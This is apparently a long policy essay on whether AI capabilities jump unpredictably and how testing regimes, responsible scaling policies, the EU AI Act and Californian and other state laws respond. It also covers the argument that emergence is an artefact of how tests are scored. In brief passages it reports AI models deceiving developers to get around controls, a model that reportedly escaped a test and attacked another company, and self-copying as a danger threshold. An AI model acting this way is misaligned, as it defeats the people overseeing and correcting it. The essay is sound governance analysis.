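| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Checks customers' identities, limits fine-tuning and blocks some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot contain | Keeps the model unreleased and secure, and considers deleting it |

Unpredictability matters most in the second row, which distinguishes between finding nothing and there being nothing to find. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly. The developer therefore could not publish the weights until doing so seemed safe enough.

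A regulator also has to decide in advance which models to test, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to do this. They suggested a compute threshold as one simple option, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. That is about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and was perhaps more than anyone had used by then. Such a threshold is objective, and a developer knows before training starts whether it applies. A run of that size would also have cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone, so its developer could presumably afford the tests. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, much as laws adjust sums of money for inflation. They said they had no definite recommendation. Legislators have since adopted compute thresholds of their own.

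The paper also uses the same figure to set an exemption, so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them. The exemption is the riskier use as algorithms improve, because setting it too high lets a dangerous model go untested, while setting a trigger too low wastes testers' time.

Licensing would go further by requiring a developer to get the government's permission before releasing a frontier model widely, as a drug company does before selling a medicine, and perhaps also before training one. The case for licensing training is that a model can do harm before its release, because thieves can steal it and companies use new models internally. Precedents exist in the United States, which requires a special certificate for flying experimental aircraft and makes most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens register with the government. Anderljung and colleagues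 thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could be excessive.

They acknowledged that they could not say how dangerous future models would be, or how soon. Their proposed regime also depends on capable models staying expensive to train. If millions of people could build one, governments would have to concentrate on misuse and on defences against it. The proposal relies on identifying risks in advance, which they admitted is "far from straightforward". They also suggested, more tentatively, that developers should predict a model's capabilities from small experiments before training it. This is compatible with unpredictable capabilities only if research can make them easier to predict, and they did call for such research. In a separate summary, *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing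 was warranted or even feasible at the time.

### Limiting the jump between generations

Anderljung and colleagues also suggested a standard against large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. Nobody can measure such a jump before it happens, so they proposed defining it by compute. A developer could train with at most some multiple, k, of the compute behind the largest model known to be safe:

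C(next) ≤ k × C(known safe)

Here C includes an allowance for more efficient algorithms. The paper does not give a value for k. A smaller k means smaller jumps between generations, but more generations to train and test. Increasing compute a hundredfold would take two generations if k were 10, four if k were 4, and seven if k were 2. If the developer trained each intermediate model from scratch only to satisfy the rule, those models together would add up to 1/(k − 1) of the final model's compute, which is 11% when k is 10, 33% when k is 4 and 100% when k is 2. A company would probably mind the time spent testing each generation more than the extra compute.

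Small steps work well if abilities grow smoothly, but if an ability rises sharply, a step of any size can cross the point where it appears. Small steps still limit how far past that point the model goes and how many new abilities arrive at once. They also give testers a slightly weaker model to compare against, which should make changes easier to notice.

The idea returned in a different form in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, and speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. He still regards a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before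 a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Even if all the other work took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a company to 26 rounds of improvement a year, and the longer waits would limit it to between four and six. A time limit still applies when progress comes from better methods rather than more compute. But it does not limit how much a model can gain in one round, which was the purpose of the 2023 proposal.

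Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep pace.

### The Bletchley summit

The British government took up this reasoning for the first AI Safety Summit, which it held at Bletchley Park in autumn 2023. Its discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, said that overall performance improves fairly predictably with scale but that particular abilities are hard to predict. The government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This is close to an alternative definition that some of Anderljung's co-authors had preferred, and it has the practical advantage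 that nobody must first judge whether a model is dangerous.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November, attributed the risks of frontier AI partly to capabilities that are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. The signatories said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. They did not create a licence, a compute threshold or any legally enforceable duty. The claim that capabilities are hard to predict therefore won much wider agreement than binding rules did. China and the United States both signed the declaration, no doubt partly because it committed them to little.

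In October 2023, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued guidance for companies on "responsible capability scaling". A company following it specifies a series of risk levels in advance, corresponding roughly to model size or capability, and commits to stricter measures at each one. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, describes the guidance and compares it with the first such policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023.

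### Testing intervals and safety margins

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, is a set of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2023). The company placed its models at the second of several safety levels. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to that level before the matching safeguards were ready.

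Such a promise is useful only if tests catch the model in time. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts improvements in method as extra computation, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, designing the tests so that a model would fail them at about one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

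Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so the warning sign should appear at 10. The worst time to test is just before the sign appears, because the developer then keeps training for a full testing interval without knowing that it has appeared.

| | The ability grows smoothly | The ability jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign appears at | 10 units | 60 units |
| Last clean test, at worst | just under 10 | just under 60 |
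| Next test | about 40 | about 240 |
| Result | caught a third below the danger point | caught at four times the danger point |

The scheme works if growth is smooth. Dividing the buffer by the interval leaves a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so training could continue to 1.5 times its current level before becoming dangerous. A later version of the policy gives the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold increase overall. At that rate the margin would last about ten weeks. At twice that pace, or an 81-fold increase in a year, it would last less than five. A company that needed longer to prepare its safeguards would have to pause training until they were ready.

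If an ability appears in a jump, the buffer provides no protection, because the early test has no weaker form of the ability to detect. Regular testing still means the model can be at most four times past the danger point when the company finds out. Testing at every doubling would cut that limit to two times.

GPT-3's addition scores suggest how much an ability can change between tests run at each quadrupling of training compute. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% while compute rose about thirteenfold, a little less than two quadruplings. If accuracy rose by the same number of percentage points with each doubling of compute, a test at the first quadrupling would have shown about 47%, up 39 points from the previous test. If the rise was abrupt, all 72 points could have come between two tests. A tester who sees 8% should therefore not assume that the next result will be close to it, even if the ability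 improves fairly smoothly.

Spacing tests by effective compute creates a further difficulty. Anthropic said it could track effective compute by a model's loss, which improves smoothly even when particular abilities do not. Testing at equal steps in effective compute therefore keeps average progress between tests roughly even, but does not guarantee even progress in hacking or biology. The company's best protection against a jump was probably to test for simpler component skills, since a complex, dangerous task is likely to require several of them, and some may appear before the full task is possible.

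Anthropic has since abandoned most of these numbers. The change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 it kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three months to six, because the shorter cycle had made teams run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size, although such uncertainty is usually a reason for a larger buffer.

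Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, does not define an interval in terms of compute. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and some internal ones. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In six months, effective compute would triple at the ninefold annual rate and increase ninefold at the 81-fold rate. The extra analyses could cover changes between Risk Reports, but they depend on Anthropic's own judgement that something important has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

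Anthropic's promise to pause has also become weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as one to stop development and deployment whenever adequate safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it may pause in others. It argues that if one company stops while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Both points are fair, and together they support the expectation of Anderljung and colleagues in 2023 that voluntary rules would probably not be enough.

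### Cost, concentration of power and regulatory capture

Compulsory rules have drawbacks. Tests take skilled people and time, as Anthropic found with its three-month cycle, and delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. Anderljung and colleagues replied that their rules would cover only a few developers and leave smaller companies free to build on models that others had already checked. They also wrote that governments should weigh the cost of compliance against the risks of unregulated development, including the effect on innovation if harm to society provoked a backlash. Their reply is convincing for testing, which costs little compared with a $100 million training run, but less so for licences to train, because refusing one stops the work before anyone has evidence about the model.

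Licences may also concentrate power, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a newcomer may not. The authors suggested subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and wide access to low-risk systems. Those measures might well help, but a licensing law would not bring them about by itself. Training costs already keep most competitors out, so a licence might change little at first. It would matter more as those costs fell, because the legal barrier would remain. Governments could also abuse the power to block a model, and the authors mostly raised questions about what checks would be needed.

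The unpredictability that motivates the rules also makes regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, a particular danger. If developers are unsure what a model can do, a regulator with less access will know even less and will depend on them for information. Anderljung and colleagues recommended independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry. Amodei has since proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators would reduce the regulator's dependence more directly than rules about officials' careers, if they can report what they find.

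Several of the 2023 authors worked for companies that the rules would have covered. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and called suspicion of bias "healthy". The conflict of interest matters more for licensing than for outside testing or the power to withdraw a model. Testing and withdrawal would constrain the authors' own employers, but a licence might constrain future competitors more than the employers, so licensing needs stronger independent justification.

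Some critics would rather rely on liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which capability will be dangerous. But a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and paying afterward does not undo the harm. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues for regulation in addition to liability, and says that complying with the regulations should not shield a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's strategy, agrees on this.

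## What laws and official codes took from the argument

Legislators in Europe and the United States have adopted many of the measures that researchers proposed in 2023, including compute thresholds, risk assessments and incident reports, but much less of the reasoning behind them. None of the laws and codes in the table depends on the claim that dangerous capabilities arrive in sudden jumps. Most rest on a weaker assumption, such as that a finished model may have abilities nobody has found yet.

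| Text | Models covered | Treatment of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Does without it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assumes that some abilities come to light only after release |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute | Assumes it, with duties that start before training |
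| EU Code of Practice (2025) | As in the AI Act | Assumes surprises, but requires forecasts |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Assumes only that dangerous capabilities could emerge |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, lists dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. It describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and as depending on its autonomy and the tools it can use. Neither the definition nor the recital's reasoning requires capabilities to jump unpredictably.

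The closest thing to an argument from unpredictability is a sentence in Recital 111, which says that people could better understand the full range of a model's capabilities once it is on the market. This claim concerns undetected abilities, so it does not depend on sudden jumps.

In Recital 111, the legislators also introduced the compute threshold. They described training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, but they also wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. The 2022 research supports treating compute as an approximation better than it supports treating it as a strong predictor, because it found that overall performance follows compute while particular abilities may not.

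Under Article 51, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. CSET (2025) lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this group. Their developers must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

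A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Recital 112, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that developers can know this before training ends because they have to plan and allocate the compute in advance. Article 52 then lets the developer argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the group unless the developer convinces the Commission. This is the most precautionary part of the scheme, because the Commission does not first have to show that the model is dangerous.

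The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor, according to the AI Act Service Desk's answers to common questions.

The Act's definition of systemic risk fits the argument from unpredictability badly, because it is framed in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. California's SB 53 similarly covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". Both definitions can still cover some dangers whose timing nobody predicted, because a developer can foresee a kind of harm without being able to say when it will become possible. For example, developers have known for years that some future model might help people make biological weapons. A danger of a kind nobody had thought of would be much harder to bring under either definition.

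The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists 11 changes, none of them to Article 51. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) that the regulation also does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The threshold in Article 51 is therefore still 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Act requires the Commission to change it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

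### The Code of Practice and its duty to forecast

The Act is fairly vague about how a developer should assess and reduce systemic risk. The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety chapter, and Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 proposal for testing and licensing, was one of the chapter's vice-chairs. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had voiced support for the code and that Meta had refused to sign it.

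Developers who sign the code recognise the precautionary principle for risks that the available science cannot yet fully assess. On that basis, they should extrapolate from current research and adoption when they identify risks. Precaution in the code is thus a reason to forecast, whereas people who argue from capability jumps invoke it in place of forecasts, which they say nobody can make.

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to plan for capabilities their models do not yet have. A signatory must divide each major risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what the model can do. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions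 and uncertainties.

Unlike a single best-guess date, such estimates let a developer work out how likely its security measures are to be late. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance of passing the next tier within six months and a 50% chance within 14 months, and its new security measures will take nine months to build. If it aims to finish in 14 months, it can wait five months before starting, but it has an even chance of being late. To reduce that chance to 10%, it must finish in six months, which means it should have started three months ago.

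Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must act before proceeding if it is reasonably foreseeable that a risk will soon be unacceptable, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. A forecast can therefore trigger this if-then commitment without anyone having observed the dangerous capability.

A developer who accepted the strongest version of premise 2, that nobody can forecast such capabilities at all, could not meaningfully comply. But the code requires only what a developer can "reasonably foresee", and the developer may give a wide range of dates. Weak accountability is probably the bigger problem. Signatories choose their own tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, and they give their forecasts to the EU's AI Office but need not publish them in full. CSET criticised the code for requiring public summaries only under limited conditions. Without the forecasts, outsiders cannot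 judge how good a company's past estimates were.

The code allows for forecasts that fail. Signatories must include open-ended testing that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as amounts of time or compute, and monitor models after release. They must also include a safety margin to cover capabilities that tests miss and improvements made after testing. The code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number. Anthropic had already dropped its own sixfold buffer, so a signatory may find it hard to justify any particular margin.

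Developers may use estimates they have produced together, and in March 2026 a taskforce of signatories took up the question of how to combine them. Averaging helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose five companies forecast the same date, each with a typical error of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5)

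If developers' errors are independent, averaging reduces the error to 45% of σ, the standard deviation of a single developer's error. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, the figure is 77%. Their errors are unlikely to be independent because they read the same research and use similar methods, and averaging would not remove a surprise that all of them missed. Developers would also need to agree on common tiers, because the code lets each company define its own.

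The taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some developers include in their safety frameworks, at its fourth meeting in July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes these as covering cases where a developer considers advancing its models because a competitor has deployed potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office said companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Such a clause can considerably weaken the forecasting duty, since a company may correctly predict a danger and still proceed because a competitor already has.

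The code's legal weight is also limited. CSET described a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would treat following the code as compliance with the Act, and thought it a strong incentive to sign. But the recitals of the Digital Omnibus say that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although developers can still rely on a code that regulators have assessed as adequate.

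### The executive order and California's first bill

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had given as an example that July. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Companies had to tell the federal government about such training runs, the security of the models and the results of safety tests. This information would be useful to a government whether capabilities jumped or grew steadily, so the requirements could be justified without claiming that jumps were unpredictable. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

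The California bill SB 1047 would have required much more, and earlier. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), describes the bill as it stood that June. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. After training, the developer would have had to assess the model's risks, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2028, an outside auditor would also have had to certify compliance.

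Starting before training makes sense if nobody can predict what a model will do, but the same assumption made the June version hard to comply with. The safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk, and name tests sufficient to show this. A developer who cannot predict a model's abilities can honestly promise to test it and to stop if something goes wrong, but can give little assurance about the result. Read strictly, the bill might have prevented developers from training some large models, although the committee insisted it was neither a licensing scheme nor a ban. Legislators later replaced the demand for assurance with a duty to take reasonable care, which a developer can meet without predicting what a model will do.

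The bill's threshold also required that the compute cost more than $100 million. This protected small companies, and the committee used it to show that the requirements were not onerous. It would also have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. If prices halved, a training run that had cost $120 million would cost $60 million and fall outside the law, though the model would be just as capable. The proposed regulator could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

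Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules informed by empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He therefore accepted the conclusion of the precautionary argument but rejected compute as the way to apply it. His first objection is a sound criticism of the threshold, but the veto did not address the risk from small models either.

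### SB 53 and the later state laws

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and the next bill, SB 53, was designed to implement their recommendations and became law in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called it a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Developers with models above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They decide for themselves which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them.

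The legislature's findings come close to the language of emergence, though they seem to use "emerge" only to mean "appear". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, says that incident reports will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The sentence is conditional and doesn't address whether such capabilities would come suddenly or whether a developer could have forecast them.

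The reporting duty does not quite match this finding. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis shows that legislators narrowed some categories to actual harm to meet opponents' concerns.

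A dangerous capability could therefore emerge without a reportable incident. In August 2026, members of Congress described an OpenAI model that had reportedly escaped from a test and attacked another company. They said SB 53 would probably require a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI in doing so, or if the damage was enormous.

Other parts of SB 53 are more likely to give early warning. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of risk from models they use internally. These summaries would reveal a new capability if the developer had found it and recognised the danger. An independent audit might help if the developer had missed the capability or its danger, but legislators removed the audit requirement from the bill.

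New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A shorter deadline is more valuable if dangers can develop quickly, but neither duty depends on the claim that capabilities jump. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This requirement, the main addition in Illinois, doesn't depend on the claim either. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but would have to test the model to find abilities the company missed.

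### Compute thresholds as a filter

If particular abilities are unpredictable, a regulator can use training compute to decide whom to examine, but not to predict what the examination will find. Researchers disagree about whether that makes compute a good enough measure for a law.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because small models can outperform larger ones. Nobody can work out from a scaling law how much compute makes a model dangerous, so the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP do not mark any known point of danger.

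Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds for a narrower purpose in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They proposed using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but thought it should not determine on its own which safeguards a model needs. Compute has the practical advantages that Anderljung and colleagues had noted, and outsiders can also verify it to some extent.

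A compute threshold used as a filter has to select most of the models worth testing without causing too many unnecessary tests, but it does not have to mark the point where danger begins. Hooker's objection then matters mainly for models below the threshold, which the laws treat differently. The EU can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. SB 53 grants no such power, and the committee's analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill. Her criticism is therefore more damaging to the Californian law, although that law also demands less of the developers it covers.

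Any fixed compute threshold becomes less suitable as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Soon after that, it would fall below the EU's threshold too. Developers also use more and more compute for their largest models, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most advanced.

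Hooker suggested thresholds that change over time, for instance by covering a top percentage of the models released each year. This would keep the number of models under examination manageable, but coverage would depend on how close a model is to the frontier rather than how dangerous it is. A model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out, and over time more people will be able to build or run it. California's legislators recognized this problem, writing in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new laws may then be necessary.

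California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute over any direct measure of capability. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to approve any change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, which would presumably have been faster.

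### Capability gains outside the model

Even a threshold that was always up to date would miss improvements made after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains" because people can make them without a better model. They argue that rules based on testing models before release become less effective as these gains account for more of AI's progress.

One source is the computation used to run a model. A system that works longer on a problem, or produces and combines many answers, can perform like a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, using such a technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

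Another source of new capabilities is the software around a model, often called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and directs its work. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a hacking campaign. Scaffolds cost little compared with training a model, and once people know how to build one, the method spreads freely.

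Access to restricted assets, such as the classified data governments hold on weapons and undisclosed software flaws, can also make a model more capable. The effect is hard to estimate because the developers who test a model do not have these assets. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. A gain of that size could make a 10²³ FLOP model perform like a 10²⁶ FLOP model on that task. If someone supplied the data only when running the model, the model's legal status would not change.

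The laws' compute totals leave out most of these gains. The EU counts compute used to improve a model before deployment, while California counts compute used for training and for the developer's later modifications. Neither counts the compute a customer uses to run the model, or the effect of a customer's scaffold. Some provisions do cover such gains once a model is over the threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against unsafe modifications, including combinations with other software. Under the EU code, signatories should consider the software and run-time compute that people can reasonably be expected to use. The EU can also consider tools and autonomy when it designates a smaller model.

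Capability gains from outside the model vary in how predictable they are, so they are not all evidence for sudden, unpredictable jumps. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for gains from computation at run time, where researchers have begun to find scaling laws. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and those from restricted assets are harder still, because even today's baseline is difficult to establish. For now, they write, it is difficult to make forecasting "load-bearing for frontier safety". That caution applies to the EU code's forecasts, which have to cover gains from all these sources.

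One objection to their argument is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and many other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier, so the developers of the largest models may still be the right people to regulate. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheap improvements let many more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if the best performance still comes from the frontier. Both points seem right to me, but they describe different stages.

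A compute threshold will probably cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but probably not everyone who can reproduce that capability a year later.

Developers could adapt their tests by asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of searching for its absolute limit. Goemans and colleagues also want regulators to look beyond models. Companies that build unusually capable systems on other people's models could run their own safety tests. Cloud providers might watch for suspicious content combined with a spike in computation, although this raises serious problems of privacy, law and cost. Some protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would not involve AI companies. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which might carry less of the burden if other companies shared it. But Google is also a large cloud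 provider and would face some of the new duties.

Critics may answer that these alternatives are premature and would spread limited resources too thinly. Goemans and colleagues respond with their own precautionary argument that waiting until model-level rules have demonstrably failed could leave governments unprepared. Their first requests are mostly for research, better measurement and monitoring, so acting early would waste fairly little if the problem turned out to be smaller than they expect.

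## Whether the jumps come from the way abilities are scored

The argument for acting before a danger is visible starts from the claim that some abilities appear suddenly. Almost all the evidence for this claim comes from test scores. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University, argued that the scoring created many of the jumps. It proposed that the models had been improving gradually, and that researchers saw leaps because they used metrics, or scoring rules, that make gradual gains look sudden.

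### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens, and that a model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of the others. An all-or-nothing metric counts the answer only if all L tokens are right, so the average score is about

score ≈ p^L

A partial-credit metric might count the wrong tokens instead, which will number L × (1 − p) on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

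| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens out of 10, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model in the first row gets most of its tokens right, but someone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. Halving the model's errors raises its score in that column to 11%, and halving them again raises it to 35%.

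The formula fits with scaling laws because p equals e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on each token. This makes the all-or-nothing score about e^(−L × ℓ). If L × ℓ were 8 for a small model and halved with each step up in size, the scores at five successive sizes would be 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The loss falls at a steady rate throughout, so anyone who had measured it at the first three sizes could have forecast the score at the fifth. The formula is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, real errors are not independent.

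Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer is often a single letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. The probability a model gives the right option might rise from 5% to 30% without earning any credit, and the model then gets the full point once that option becomes the most likely. This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If models passed the thresholds for different questions at different sizes, the total score would rise gradually. For the total to jump, models have to pass the thresholds for many questions at about the same size, which suggests that those questions depend on a shared skill.

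Schaeffer and colleagues named two lesser causes. One is that tests have too few questions. A model with a true score of 0.6% has a better than even chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, so researchers may record a weak ability as absent. The other is that there are too few large models, which leaves a gap in the graph where the rise occurs.

Even if scoring created the jump, the model must still have improved quickly. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with a thirteenfold increase in parameters. For an answer of any length, the formula implies that the loss summed over the whole answer fell elevenfold, from about 2.5 to 0.22. Average loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. The calculation assumes that the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it; if it always picks the most likely token, a smaller drop could produce the same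 jump. Still, GPT-3's errors on sums probably shrank much faster than its general scaling law would have predicted, even if they shrank smoothly.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first had four sizes of GPT-3 answer two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. For four- or five-digit answers, accuracy rose steeply with model size, as earlier papers had reported. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing metric, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

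This is good evidence that the small models had some of the skill. It is weaker evidence that the skill improves smoothly with size, because the four models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and most of the rise in accuracy came between the last two, which differ in size by a factor of 26. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that the graph of improved accuracy has a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. That scale is the right choice for showing that small models score above zero, but anyone who needs correct answers will still see a jump in how often the model gives them.

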